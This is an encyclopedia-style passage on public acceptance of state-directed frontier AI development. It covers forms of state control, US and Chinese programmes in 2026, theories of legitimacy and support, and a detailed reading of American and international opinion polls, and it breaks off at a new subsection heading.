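# Public acceptance of state-directed AI development

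## What state direction of AI is, and what it means to accept it

State direction of AI means that a government decides which frontier AI systems developers build, who builds them, how fast, or for what use. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Private companies have made most of these decisions so far, and in the United States they still do. But governments now take a larger part, and some politicians and writers want them to take over development entirely.

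A government that directs AI needs the public to at least tolerate it. Large AI programmes use public money, land and electricity, and in a democracy voters can end them. It is hard to determine what leads people to tolerate state direction, or to stop tolerating it, because no state has yet run a frontier AI programme openly and for long enough to settle the question. Much of the evidence has to come from older cases such as nuclear power, spaceflight, carbon pricing and public data systems, which resemble frontier AI only in some respects.

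### From a veto to a multinational project

The forms of state direction make a rough scale, according to how much of the deciding the government takes over from the developer.

A veto over releases is at the light end of state direction. The company builds what it likes, but the government can block the release. The United States used such a power in June 2026 against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. The licence requirement therefore had the effect of a veto. Lutnick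 said he feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), export control specialists doubted that the department had the authority, since customers use AI models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June. By then, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models, so the government's involvement continued after the order ended.

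Under a licensing system, a company must wait for the government's approval, whereas under a veto it may go ahead unless the government objects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched a system in which a regulator would approve a large training run before it began, much as regulators now approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, and would decide on release later, after independent tests. The rules would apply to models trained with computing power above a threshold, usually 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when a rule based on abilities would come too late. The United States has no such system, though *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in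 Common Dreams, urged Congress to create one before AI companies sold shares to the public. China comes closer. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required providers whose public-facing services could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, a review that covers political content as well as security.

Governments also direct AI as customers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists as an achievement the agreements that the US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced in May 2026 with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Procurement becomes compulsion when the government penalizes a company for refusing its terms. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies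 to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label officials typically reserve for foreign threats. Anthropic has filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

A minority stake makes the state a part-owner without giving it control. For example, the US federal government holds about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Intel is one of 41 companies in which the government owns stakes, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In a public-private partnership, the state sets the aims and contributes laboratories, data and money, while companies contribute models and computing power. The current American example is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy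 programme.

Nationalisation means that the state takes the companies over. It remains a proposal, though no longer an obscure one. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued for it because oligarchs should not hold what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. People also apply the word to partial public ownership. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed moving half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea as nationalisation. A pollster who asks about "nationalising AI" without defining it may therefore collect answers to several different questions.

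A single state project goes further than public ownership, under which a government could own three AI laboratories and let them compete. It would gather all frontier development into one organisation and close or absorb the other laboratories. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every kind of mental work, but Congress has not created one.

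The last form is a multinational project, in which several states share the work and the control. Belfield's proposal, which also has not been carried out, is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining.

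The place of a form of state direction on the scale is a poor guide to how strongly people will feel its effects. The June 2026 veto took away a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people, but few Americans probably noticed any change in their lives when the government bought a stake in Intel.

### Restraining and promoting direction

The scale also leaves out the purpose of the control. Restraining direction slows development, blocks it or sets conditions on it, while promoting direction funds, owns, commands or accelerates it. The order against Anthropic was restraining, and the Genesis Mission is promoting. Several of the forms can serve either purpose. For example, a state that owned the only frontier laboratory could push it to develop AI as fast as possible, or could hold it to a slower pace than competing companies would ever keep.

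Approval of state restraint of AI is no evidence of approval of state promotion, because the reasons for the two differ and often conflict. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control has reason to want a government veto and to dislike a crash programme. Someone who fears China more may want the crash programme and see the veto as self-sabotage. Both could truthfully say that the government should play a larger role in AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result from the US midterm elections that month, when more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is good evidence that voters care about the issue, but it doesn't show whether they want the government to slow AI down or use it to get ahead of other countries.

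Officials tend to present competitiveness and safety together. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, said in an October 2026 interview that the goal was to keep winning and to do so responsibly. According to MeriTalk's summary, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he wanted the government to check companies' safety claims for itself, and also warned against a general slowdown because rival nations would carry on. People who approve of the task force might therefore support the safety checks, the effort to stay ahead, or both.

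Anthropic's position shows that someone can support AI regulation without accepting state direction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November 2026 for mandatory testing and for rules that would block the training or deployment of models whose abilities outrun their safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had also gone to court rather than build what the Pentagon wanted on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic has commercial interests that a citizen lacks, but a citizen could consistently hold both positions too.

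### American and Chinese arrangements in late 2026

The main American programme for promoting AI development is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific datasets and AI models trained on them, and to apply it to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Companies would join through partnership agreements, with rules on who owns the resulting inventions.

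A year later the programme is still small. Its first-year cohort has 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Anthropic alone has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams, which is about seventy times the programme's federal and industry commitments combined. The Manhattan Project, to which Trump's order compares the programme, had no private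 competitor on that relative scale. The comparison suits the urgent rhetoric better than the programme itself, which works on models for science and leaves general-purpose frontier AI to the companies.

The state's efforts to restrain AI development depend mostly on companies' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release, and Lichtenberg stressed that compliance was voluntary. The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

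On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised four layers of control: internal safeguards on their models, a team to check that the safeguards work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The one-page accord, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, allows that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". For now, nothing enforces them. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes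 that this seemed to be a turn away from the government scrutiny that the June order had set up.

The task force followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs this "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and of overregulating it. Its charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Most recently, on 3 December, the six companies met with the task force and agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

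How long this will last is uncertain, and voluntary restraint may be a step toward compulsory restraint. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues describe them as eager to investigate the technology companies but without an agreed plan for AI. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei wants Congress to let the government halt the development of a model that has grown too powerful to contain, and that the heads of OpenAI argued on the same day for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

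China has directed AI by national plan since July 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government then chose companies to lead particular fields, including Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 shifted the emphasis from invention to use, and aims to have AI applications in more than 90% of certain parts of the economy by 2030. Private firms build most of the leading Chinese models, while the state sets the goals, supplies money and infrastructure, and reviews AI services for the public before they launch.

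### Going along with a policy and agreeing with it

Suppose a government builds a data centre for its AI programme at the edge of a town. One resident dislikes the noise and the strain on the power grid, but does not file an objection, join a protest or change how they vote.

The resident accepts the data centre but does not support it. Acceptance means going along with a policy without resisting it, whatever one thinks of it. Support is stronger, because it requires positive approval. An official who counts objections will find none and may report that the town is content.

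Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those governed that an authority has the right to decide, which is separate from whether they like the decision. The resident may well think that somebody has to choose sites for data centres and that the government has the right to do so, but that it chose badly this time. A neighbour who works in construction might welcome the data centre and still think that the ministry had no right to override the town council.

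Normative legitimacy means that the authority actually has the right to decide, whatever either of them believes. If the ministry broke the law or deceived the town, public approval does not make up for it. Nor does public anger alone remove the ministry's right to decide if it acted within a fair and lawful mandate. Philosophers disagree about what confers this right, and opinion polls cannot settle the dispute.

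The resident may be silent for different reasons, which affect how long the silence will last. An indifferent resident may start objecting after the first high electricity bill, and a resigned one after another town wins a case against a similar project. A frightened resident will stay silent only as long as objecting is dangerous, and may even tell a pollster that the data centre is a good idea. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means stating a view one does not hold because the true one is risky to express. A resident who stays silent out of respect for the government's right to decide will probably tolerate more noise from the data centre than the others, but may turn against the project after learning that officials rigged the choice of site.

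Anthropic's response to the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 is a documented case of acceptance without support. The company obeyed at once, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, but called the order a misunderstanding. MeriTalk quotes it as saying that the government should have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and that this order did not meet that standard. Most people never state their position this clearly, so researchers have to infer it.

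### Goodwill and results

The American political scientist David Easton tried to explain why some governments survive long runs of unpopular decisions. His *A Re-Assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975) distinguishes two kinds of support. Specific support is approval that depends on how satisfied people are with what the present authorities have recently delivered. It arises only where people can connect what they receive with something the authorities did. Diffuse support is goodwill towards an institution that outlasts particular disappointments. Easton held that it consists of trust and belief in the institution's legitimacy, and thought of it as a reservoir that a government can draw on when it has to do something people dislike. It comes partly from upbringing and partly from long experience, so it can grow or shrink over years of good or bad results.

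On this account, a new AI programme starts at a disadvantage. Nobody grew up with the Super Intelligence Force, so any diffuse support for it must come from support for older institutions, such as the presidency or the national laboratories. Specific support is also hard to gain, because a patient who takes a drug that a Genesis Mission model helped to find will most likely thank the doctor rather than the programme. Support is even harder to gain for restraining direction, because people seldom feel grateful for a veto that prevented an accident.

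Easton's distinction is harder to apply to survey data than to state. In 1974 the political scientist Arthur Miller interpreted the long fall in Americans' reported trust in government as a sign of disaffection from the political system. Jack Citrin replied that the same answers might express only dislike of the politicians then in office. Easton wrote with that exchange in mind, and the same problem arises with AI. If trust in government predicts acceptance of a state programme, we still need to know whether that acceptance would survive a change of president.

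In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a study of the European Union, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf asked what could justify a government's decisions to the people they bind. He distinguished "input" legitimacy, which decisions have when they express what citizens want through elections and public debate, from "output" legitimacy, which they have when they solve common problems that people could not solve alone. Scharpf thought the Union had to rely on output legitimacy. Majority rule requires the losers to make sacrifices for the winners, and people do so willingly only where they feel that they belong to one community. Acting on a shared interest requires much less of that feeling.

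Scharpf was writing about normative legitimacy, but his distinction applies equally well to popular beliefs. A government has performance legitimacy when people grant it the right to decide because it delivers growth, security or technical success. This is Scharpf's legitimacy from results, as the public perceives it. People already make both kinds of argument about the American arrangements. The companies that signed the Accord appeal to results when they promise the public confidence that the technology works as intended. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress, as Hindustan Times reports. Her objection is largely an appeal to participation, so evidence that the audits work would answer the companies' critics but not her.

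Five mechanisms might lead a public to accept state direction of AI. People who trust their government may accept a programme they cannot judge for themselves. Rivalry with a foreign power may make the programme's costs and controls seem necessary for defence. A share in the economic gains, whether as dividends, jobs or services, may make people want the programme to continue. Fair procedure may lead people to accept a decision that went against them, if they believe officials heard them and decided impartially. A government that controls information may hide failures and frighten critics into silence, which outsiders may mistake for consent.

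## What surveys show about support for state control of AI

All five mechanisms have to work on opinions that people already hold. Pollsters have asked Americans about most forms of state direction, often about restraining AI companies, but seldom about state ownership of them and hardly ever about a state project to build frontier AI itself. They have nearly always measured support rather than acceptance, and people who say they support a policy may never have thought about it before being asked.

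### Vetoes and reviews

Most American adults support a government veto over AI releases in principle. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 81% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". Verasight surveyed 1,690 people on 18 and 19 June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was a week old and still in force. Support hardly differed by party, at 83% among Democrats and 80% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

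The question's wording helped raise support. Respondents could choose between two degrees of support and two of opposition, but they could not say that they didn't know. The question also assumed that the system was risky, which companies and governments usually disagree about. Verasight then asked the same people whom they trusted more to judge whether Anthropic's model was safe, and this time let them decline to answer. Thirty percent chose the US government, 14% chose the company, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. Since 81% had approved of a veto in general, at least 37% of the sample (81% plus 56%, minus 100%) must have done so while having no view on whose judgement to trust about the veto then in force.

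Support for compulsory review before release is lower, but the questions used to measure it were better. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the order against Anthropic. Most questions asked respondents to choose between two policies, each described in a sentence or two, or answer "not sure". Respondents preferred required government review of the most advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The voluntary option was roughly what the administration had set up that month. Respondents also preferred standards that the government writes and enforces to standards that companies write for themselves, by 62% to 24%.

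Some of the institute's other questions described a single policy along with the case against it. The full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that respondents heard critics' warning that government testing of models might give officials too much influence over private companies and slow American AI down. The testing was still supported by 59% and opposed by 23%. That was the lowest support for any of the institute's eight questions about federal oversight. The highest, 78%, was for mandatory safety and security standards when the only alternative was no regulation. Mandatory standards restrict a company far more than tests do, so support evidently depends more on the alternative the pollster offers than on how much power the government would have.

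Pollsters with other sponsors get results similar to those of the institute, whose focus on the risks of advanced AI might lead it to ask questions that favour regulation. Gallup found that 80% of Americans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 registered voters in December 2025 preferred careful development to a rapid advance meant to keep ahead of countries like China.

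These questions are all about the state restraining AI, and people are less enthusiastic about the state promoting it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of October 2026, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Fathom's *AI Governance*, which reports on a national survey from spring 2026, comes closer to asking about a state programme. Only 36% of respondents thought it very important that the government build public AI infrastructure, one of the lowest scores among twenty aims. But when they had to choose, 50% preferred public infrastructure and 37% preferred to leave it to private companies.

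### The government's last word

Verasight also asked who should prevail when the government and an AI company disagree about safety. Of those surveyed, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the company, and 35% were not sure. Young adults were the most willing to side with the government, at 58%.

"The government" in that question could mean a regulator, Congress or the president, and public support for them differs. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The three public bodies together drew about 60%, much as in the AI Policy Institute's question about standards. But the president came last among them, and the June order, the Accord and the task force all came from the president's administration. Support for the federal government as a whole is higher when the states are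 the only alternative. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 52% of 1,330 adults wanted the federal government to lead AI regulation, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were not sure.

Much of the support for a government veto may come from distrust of the technology companies rather than trust in the government. In 2019, 58% of voters told Fox News that big government was a greater threat to the country's future than big technology companies, and 35% said the reverse. By 2026, 52% named the technology companies and 47% the government (Fox News, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026). Support for a veto could shrink if people came to see the government as the greater threat again.

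### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February and March 2026 allows a rough test of that possibility, because the government wanted fewer limits on AI than the company did. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline in late February to grant the military broader access to its models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the "supply chain risk" label followed in early March. The military objected to a company setting the terms, but Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

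Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on 25 February, before the deadline passed. In *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), Morning Consult reports that 53% said AI companies should be free to restrict how others use their technology, including by banning domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Another 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. Asked about using emergency laws to make companies comply, 35% were in favour, 45% were against and 20% were unsure.

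Four months later, 81% of Verasight's respondents approved of a government veto. In both cases the state overrides a private company, so general attitudes toward state power over AI firms cannot explain the difference. Most people seem to support letting the government stop a company from doing something dangerous, and fewer support letting it make a company do something the company itself calls dangerous.

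The Morning Consult question named surveillance and autonomous weapons, which frighten people in both parties, so some respondents may have been rejecting those uses without caring who decides about them. Change Research avoided this problem in one question of a poll of 1,541 registered voters, conducted between 8 and 12 March. It asked what should happen if a company did not want the military to use its software for "certain purposes", without specifying them. 42% of respondents supported the company's right to decide, 23% preferred a compromise between the two sides, and 17% supported the military's right to use any important American technology. Companies therefore lead even when the question does not mention the alarming uses, though they fall short of a majority.

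Change Research's other question described the actual dispute and named Anthropic and Hegseth. Overall, 47% of respondents sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth, while 21% were not sure. The parties were far apart on this question. Among Democrats, 78% sided with Anthropic, while 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and only 14% with the company. In the Morning Consult poll, where respondents chose between company limits and full military access without any names, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans backed the companies. The polls differ in date, sample and wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the names, but the names probably made some difference. Republicans were also the exception on compulsion in February, when 54% of them favoured emergency laws, compared with 28% of Democrats.

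Morning Consult (2026) conducted a second poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, surveying 2,200 adults between 6 and 8 March (ARI, 2026). Asked about limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools "to protect Americans' privacy and constitutional rights", 57% were in favour, 26% were against and 17% were unsure. Because the question gave a reason to support the limits but none to oppose them, 57% is not a very high figure.

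### Shares and public ownership

Of the forms of public ownership, the best evidence is on Senator Sanders's proposal to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, because Verasight tested it in an experiment. The firm told a random half of its respondents that "a Senator" had proposed the law and the other half that Sanders had, and otherwise asked the same questions. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, a gap that chance alone could produce with about 840 people in each half. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it, a larger gap but one measured on fewer people.

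Even the lower figure is surprisingly high for a plan to take half the stock of some of the country's most valuable companies. But it is weak evidence of support for state control, because Verasight again offered no "don't know" option and asked only who would own the stock, not what the owner would do with it. A respondent could want a share of the profits without wanting officials to decide which models a company trains, so the question measures support for shared gains more than support for state direction.

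Public ownership and operation, in which the government both owns and runs an industry, is a harder test of support. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll of Democratic voters. A large majority supported public ownership and operation of healthcare and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for the railways. For AI, supporters far outnumbered opponents, but the project does not claim a majority, so a good many voters may have had no opinion. The project commissioned the poll and argues in the same article that candidates should embrace nationalisation. The results suggest that a Democratic candidate could propose public ownership of AI without frightening the party's own voters, but the poll covered only Democrats, so how the rest of the country would respond is unknown.

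### Whom people would trust to run frontier AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey in which RAND, a research organisation, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The question, asked in March and April 2025, did not mention ownership. Respondents picked one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary", and "none of the above".

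Respondents chose "none of the above" most often. The multinational and public-private partnerships came next, and together they drew more than half of the people who made a substantive choice. Private firms and the US government drew moderate shares. Most of the same respondents thought it was important for somebody to oversee the most capable systems. On a scale up to 10, 78% rated the importance of oversight at 6 or higher, including 48% who rated it 10.

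Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults in which national government came out higher than in the RAND result. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, including AI that far exceeds the best human performance, respondents put international scientific organisations first, national government agencies a very close second, independent scientific organisations third and technology companies fourth. The results differ partly because the questions concerned different roles, since people may be happy for an agency to decide about a technology that they would not want it to operate. "Regulatory agencies" may also sound more expert and less political than "the US government".

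The institute works to reduce the risks of advanced technology, and its respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned extreme risks and the possibility of very rapid progress. This probably strengthened their wish for caution. Of the respondents, 64% wanted developers either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that people could control it safely. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives the full results, divides respondents by their attitude to expert-level AI, meaning AI that matches skilled human experts across many tasks. The 17% who accepted its development under current conditions tended to want technology companies to decide about it. The 22% whose attitude was ambiguous typically preferred national regulatory agencies. That preference did not distinguish the 56% who opposed development under current conditions,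 so wanting caution did not necessarily mean wanting the state to decide.

RAND's data also show who prefers the US government as an operator. Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression, a method for analysing a choice among several answers. It takes one answer as the baseline, here "none of the above", and estimates how each characteristic of a respondent changes the odds of choosing another answer over it. For the US government, the equation is:

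ln(P<sub>government</sub> / P<sub>none</sub>) = −4.316 + 0.135 × C + 0.231 × L + 0.111 × M + terms for age, income and sex

P<sub>government</sub> and P<sub>none</sub> are the probabilities of the two answers. C is the respondent's concern about China becoming the world leader in AI, L is the importance they attach to American leadership, and M is the importance they attach to monitoring. The left side is a logarithm, and each extra point of concern about China adds 0.135 to it. This multiplies the odds of naming the government by e<sup>0.135</sup>, an increase of about 14%, if everything else in the equation stays the same. The ratings ran from 0 to 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), so the odds at the top of the scale are about 3.9 times those at the bottom.

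To illustrate the size of this relationship with invented numbers, suppose that among people with a concern of 1, twenty name the government for every hundred who answer "none of the above". Among otherwise similar people with a concern of 10, the equation predicts about 67 for every hundred. The difference is large, but "none of the above" is still the more common answer. The equation compares different people at one moment, so it doesn't show that frightening people about China would lead them to name the government.

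How to interpret the survey depends on what respondents meant by "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues read it as "no opinion". The question's design supports that reading, because respondents could not answer "don't know", and in other polls a quarter to a third of Americans do so when asked whom to trust or who should be in charge of AI. The regression also supports it. The more importance respondents attached to American leadership in AI, the more likely they were to choose each of the six named answers over "none of the above", even "a foreign government", which is an odd choice for someone who wants America to lead. The most likely explanation is that people who considered American leadership important had thought more about AI and so were more willing to give a definite answer.

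But the question was about trust, so people may also have chosen "none of the above" because they trusted nobody on the list. If the answer expressed only a lack of interest, people who cared more about monitoring should have been more likely to choose most of the named bodies over it. This was true of multinational partnerships and, less strongly, of the US government. But they were not measurably more likely to choose public-private partnerships over "none of the above", and they were less likely to choose private firms. Some well-informed people evidently do distrust everybody. In the Bryson Gillette survey, about a fifth of respondents trusted no one for guidance on AI safety, and the share was 26% among those who knew most about what AI can do.

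The people who gave this answer probably include both groups, but nobody can tell from the data how large each group is. A pollster could separate them by offering "don't know" and "I trust none of these" as separate options. Under either interpretation, Americans are not asking their government to run frontier AI.

Support for multinational control is also probably weaker than it appears. RAND's respondents could choose a multinational partnership without hearing what the United States would give up for it. Fathom found that 83% of Americans would slow the development of artificial general intelligence until people understand its risks better. When asked to choose, 49% preferred international coordination to slow it and 41% preferred full American control of the country's own AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports an even closer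 result from May 2026, with 51% for coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% for acting independently.

Public support for a state-run AI programme may once have been higher. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked Americans separately about building AI and managing it, and Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that 49% trusted the US military to build it, while 50% trusted university researchers. In February 2026, 14% told Morning Consult that they trusted the military most on AI decisions. Most of the drop may come from the question format, because the earlier respondents could express trust in several bodies, while the later ones had to choose among them.

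### Outside the United States

The main evidence from other countries comes from an experiment in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and said which was better. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether the aim was people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature matters to people without asking them directly, so they have less chance to give the answer that sounds most respectable.

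Safety mattered most. Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, while proposals for government rule-making won only about 3 points more often than those for rule-making by firms. The 3-point gap slightly understates the preference for government, because both proposals named the same kind of rule-maker in about 43% of the pairs. When the rule-makers differed, the figures imply that people chose the government version about 53% of the time. That preference is much weaker than the 62% to 24% that the AI Policy Institute found when it asked Americans about standards directly. People seem to care much less about who provides safety when it is offered as a separate item.

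This slight preference was not universal. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States favoured government rules, Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Confidence in the state cannot fully explain the differences, however, since Pew Research Center (2025) found that 89% of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. Preferences also varied by field of use. Across the seven countries, people preferred governments to firms for rules on AI in policing and warfare, but not for rules on AI at work.

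Respondents in China, one of the two leading AI powers, preferred national rules to international ones, and those in the United States, the other, had no clear preference. Respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules, possibly because countries without leading AI companies of their own have less to lose from sharing control.

The experiment measured views on who should regulate AI, not who should own or operate it, so its results don't show whether people support nationalisation or a state project. In China, where criticising the state can be risky, respondents may have expressed a preference for government rules partly out of caution.

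### Wording and unformed opinion

The AI Policy Institute's survey is the clearest example of how support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. The policies tested included a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, which is about the strongest restraint a government could attempt. The ban was the choice of 63% of likely voters when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when it was mandatory safety standards, though the description of the ban was almost the same. A campaigner could truthfully quote the first figure as evidence that most voters want a ban. The difference was smaller for local data centres, where 57% preferred a ban to data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred one to data centres with safeguards.

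Many people also have no settled view. At the height of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Morning Consult found that 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about it, and only 12% had heard a lot. A severe test of how much this matters is to count everyone who chose neither side as supporting the losing side, since undecided people never all take the same side.

| Question | Leading answer | Chose neither side | Still ahead if they all joined the other side? |
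|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | Standards, 78% | 14% | Yes |
| Required or voluntary review (AI Policy Institute) | Required, 65% | 14% | Yes |
| Company limits or full military access (Morning Consult) | Company limits, 53% | 18% | Barely |
| Federal or state lead on regulation (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Federal, 52% | 33% | Barely |
| Government or companies to have the final say on safety (Verasight) | Government, 49% | 35% | No |
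| Emergency laws to force companies to comply (Morning Consult) | Opposed, 45% | 20% | No |
| Government or Anthropic to judge a model's safety (Verasight) | Government, 30% | 56% | No |

The majorities for compulsory standards and reviews pass the test easily. They hold in both parties and remain when respondents are given the case against these measures, so an American government that required safety reviews of frontier AI would start with real support. The 81% for a veto and the 69% for the stock transfer cannot be tested this way, because Verasight gave respondents no way to decline.

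Support for a more general right to decide is much less secure. The government's lead of more than three to one over the companies on safety disputes would disappear if people who were unsure sided with the companies, and the 56% who had no view on Anthropic's model could still be swayed by the first politician or newspaper to reach them. Republicans' reaction to Sanders's name suggests that many people would follow a party's position. Full nationalisation and a single state project, the most ambitious forms of state direction, do not yet have a national majority behind them, and a government that proposed either would have to build support almost from nothing.

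## How trust in government becomes acceptance of its programmes

A government that lacks support for an AI programme may still be able to draw on the trust people place in it for other reasons. Hardly any voter can check whether a frontier model is safe, or whether a new supercomputer will yield the medicines a minister promises, so most have to decide whether to rely on the people who make these claims. Psychologists call this social trust, which *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines as the willingness to rely on those responsible for managing technology, the environment, medicine and other matters of public safety.

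### Trust in place of knowledge

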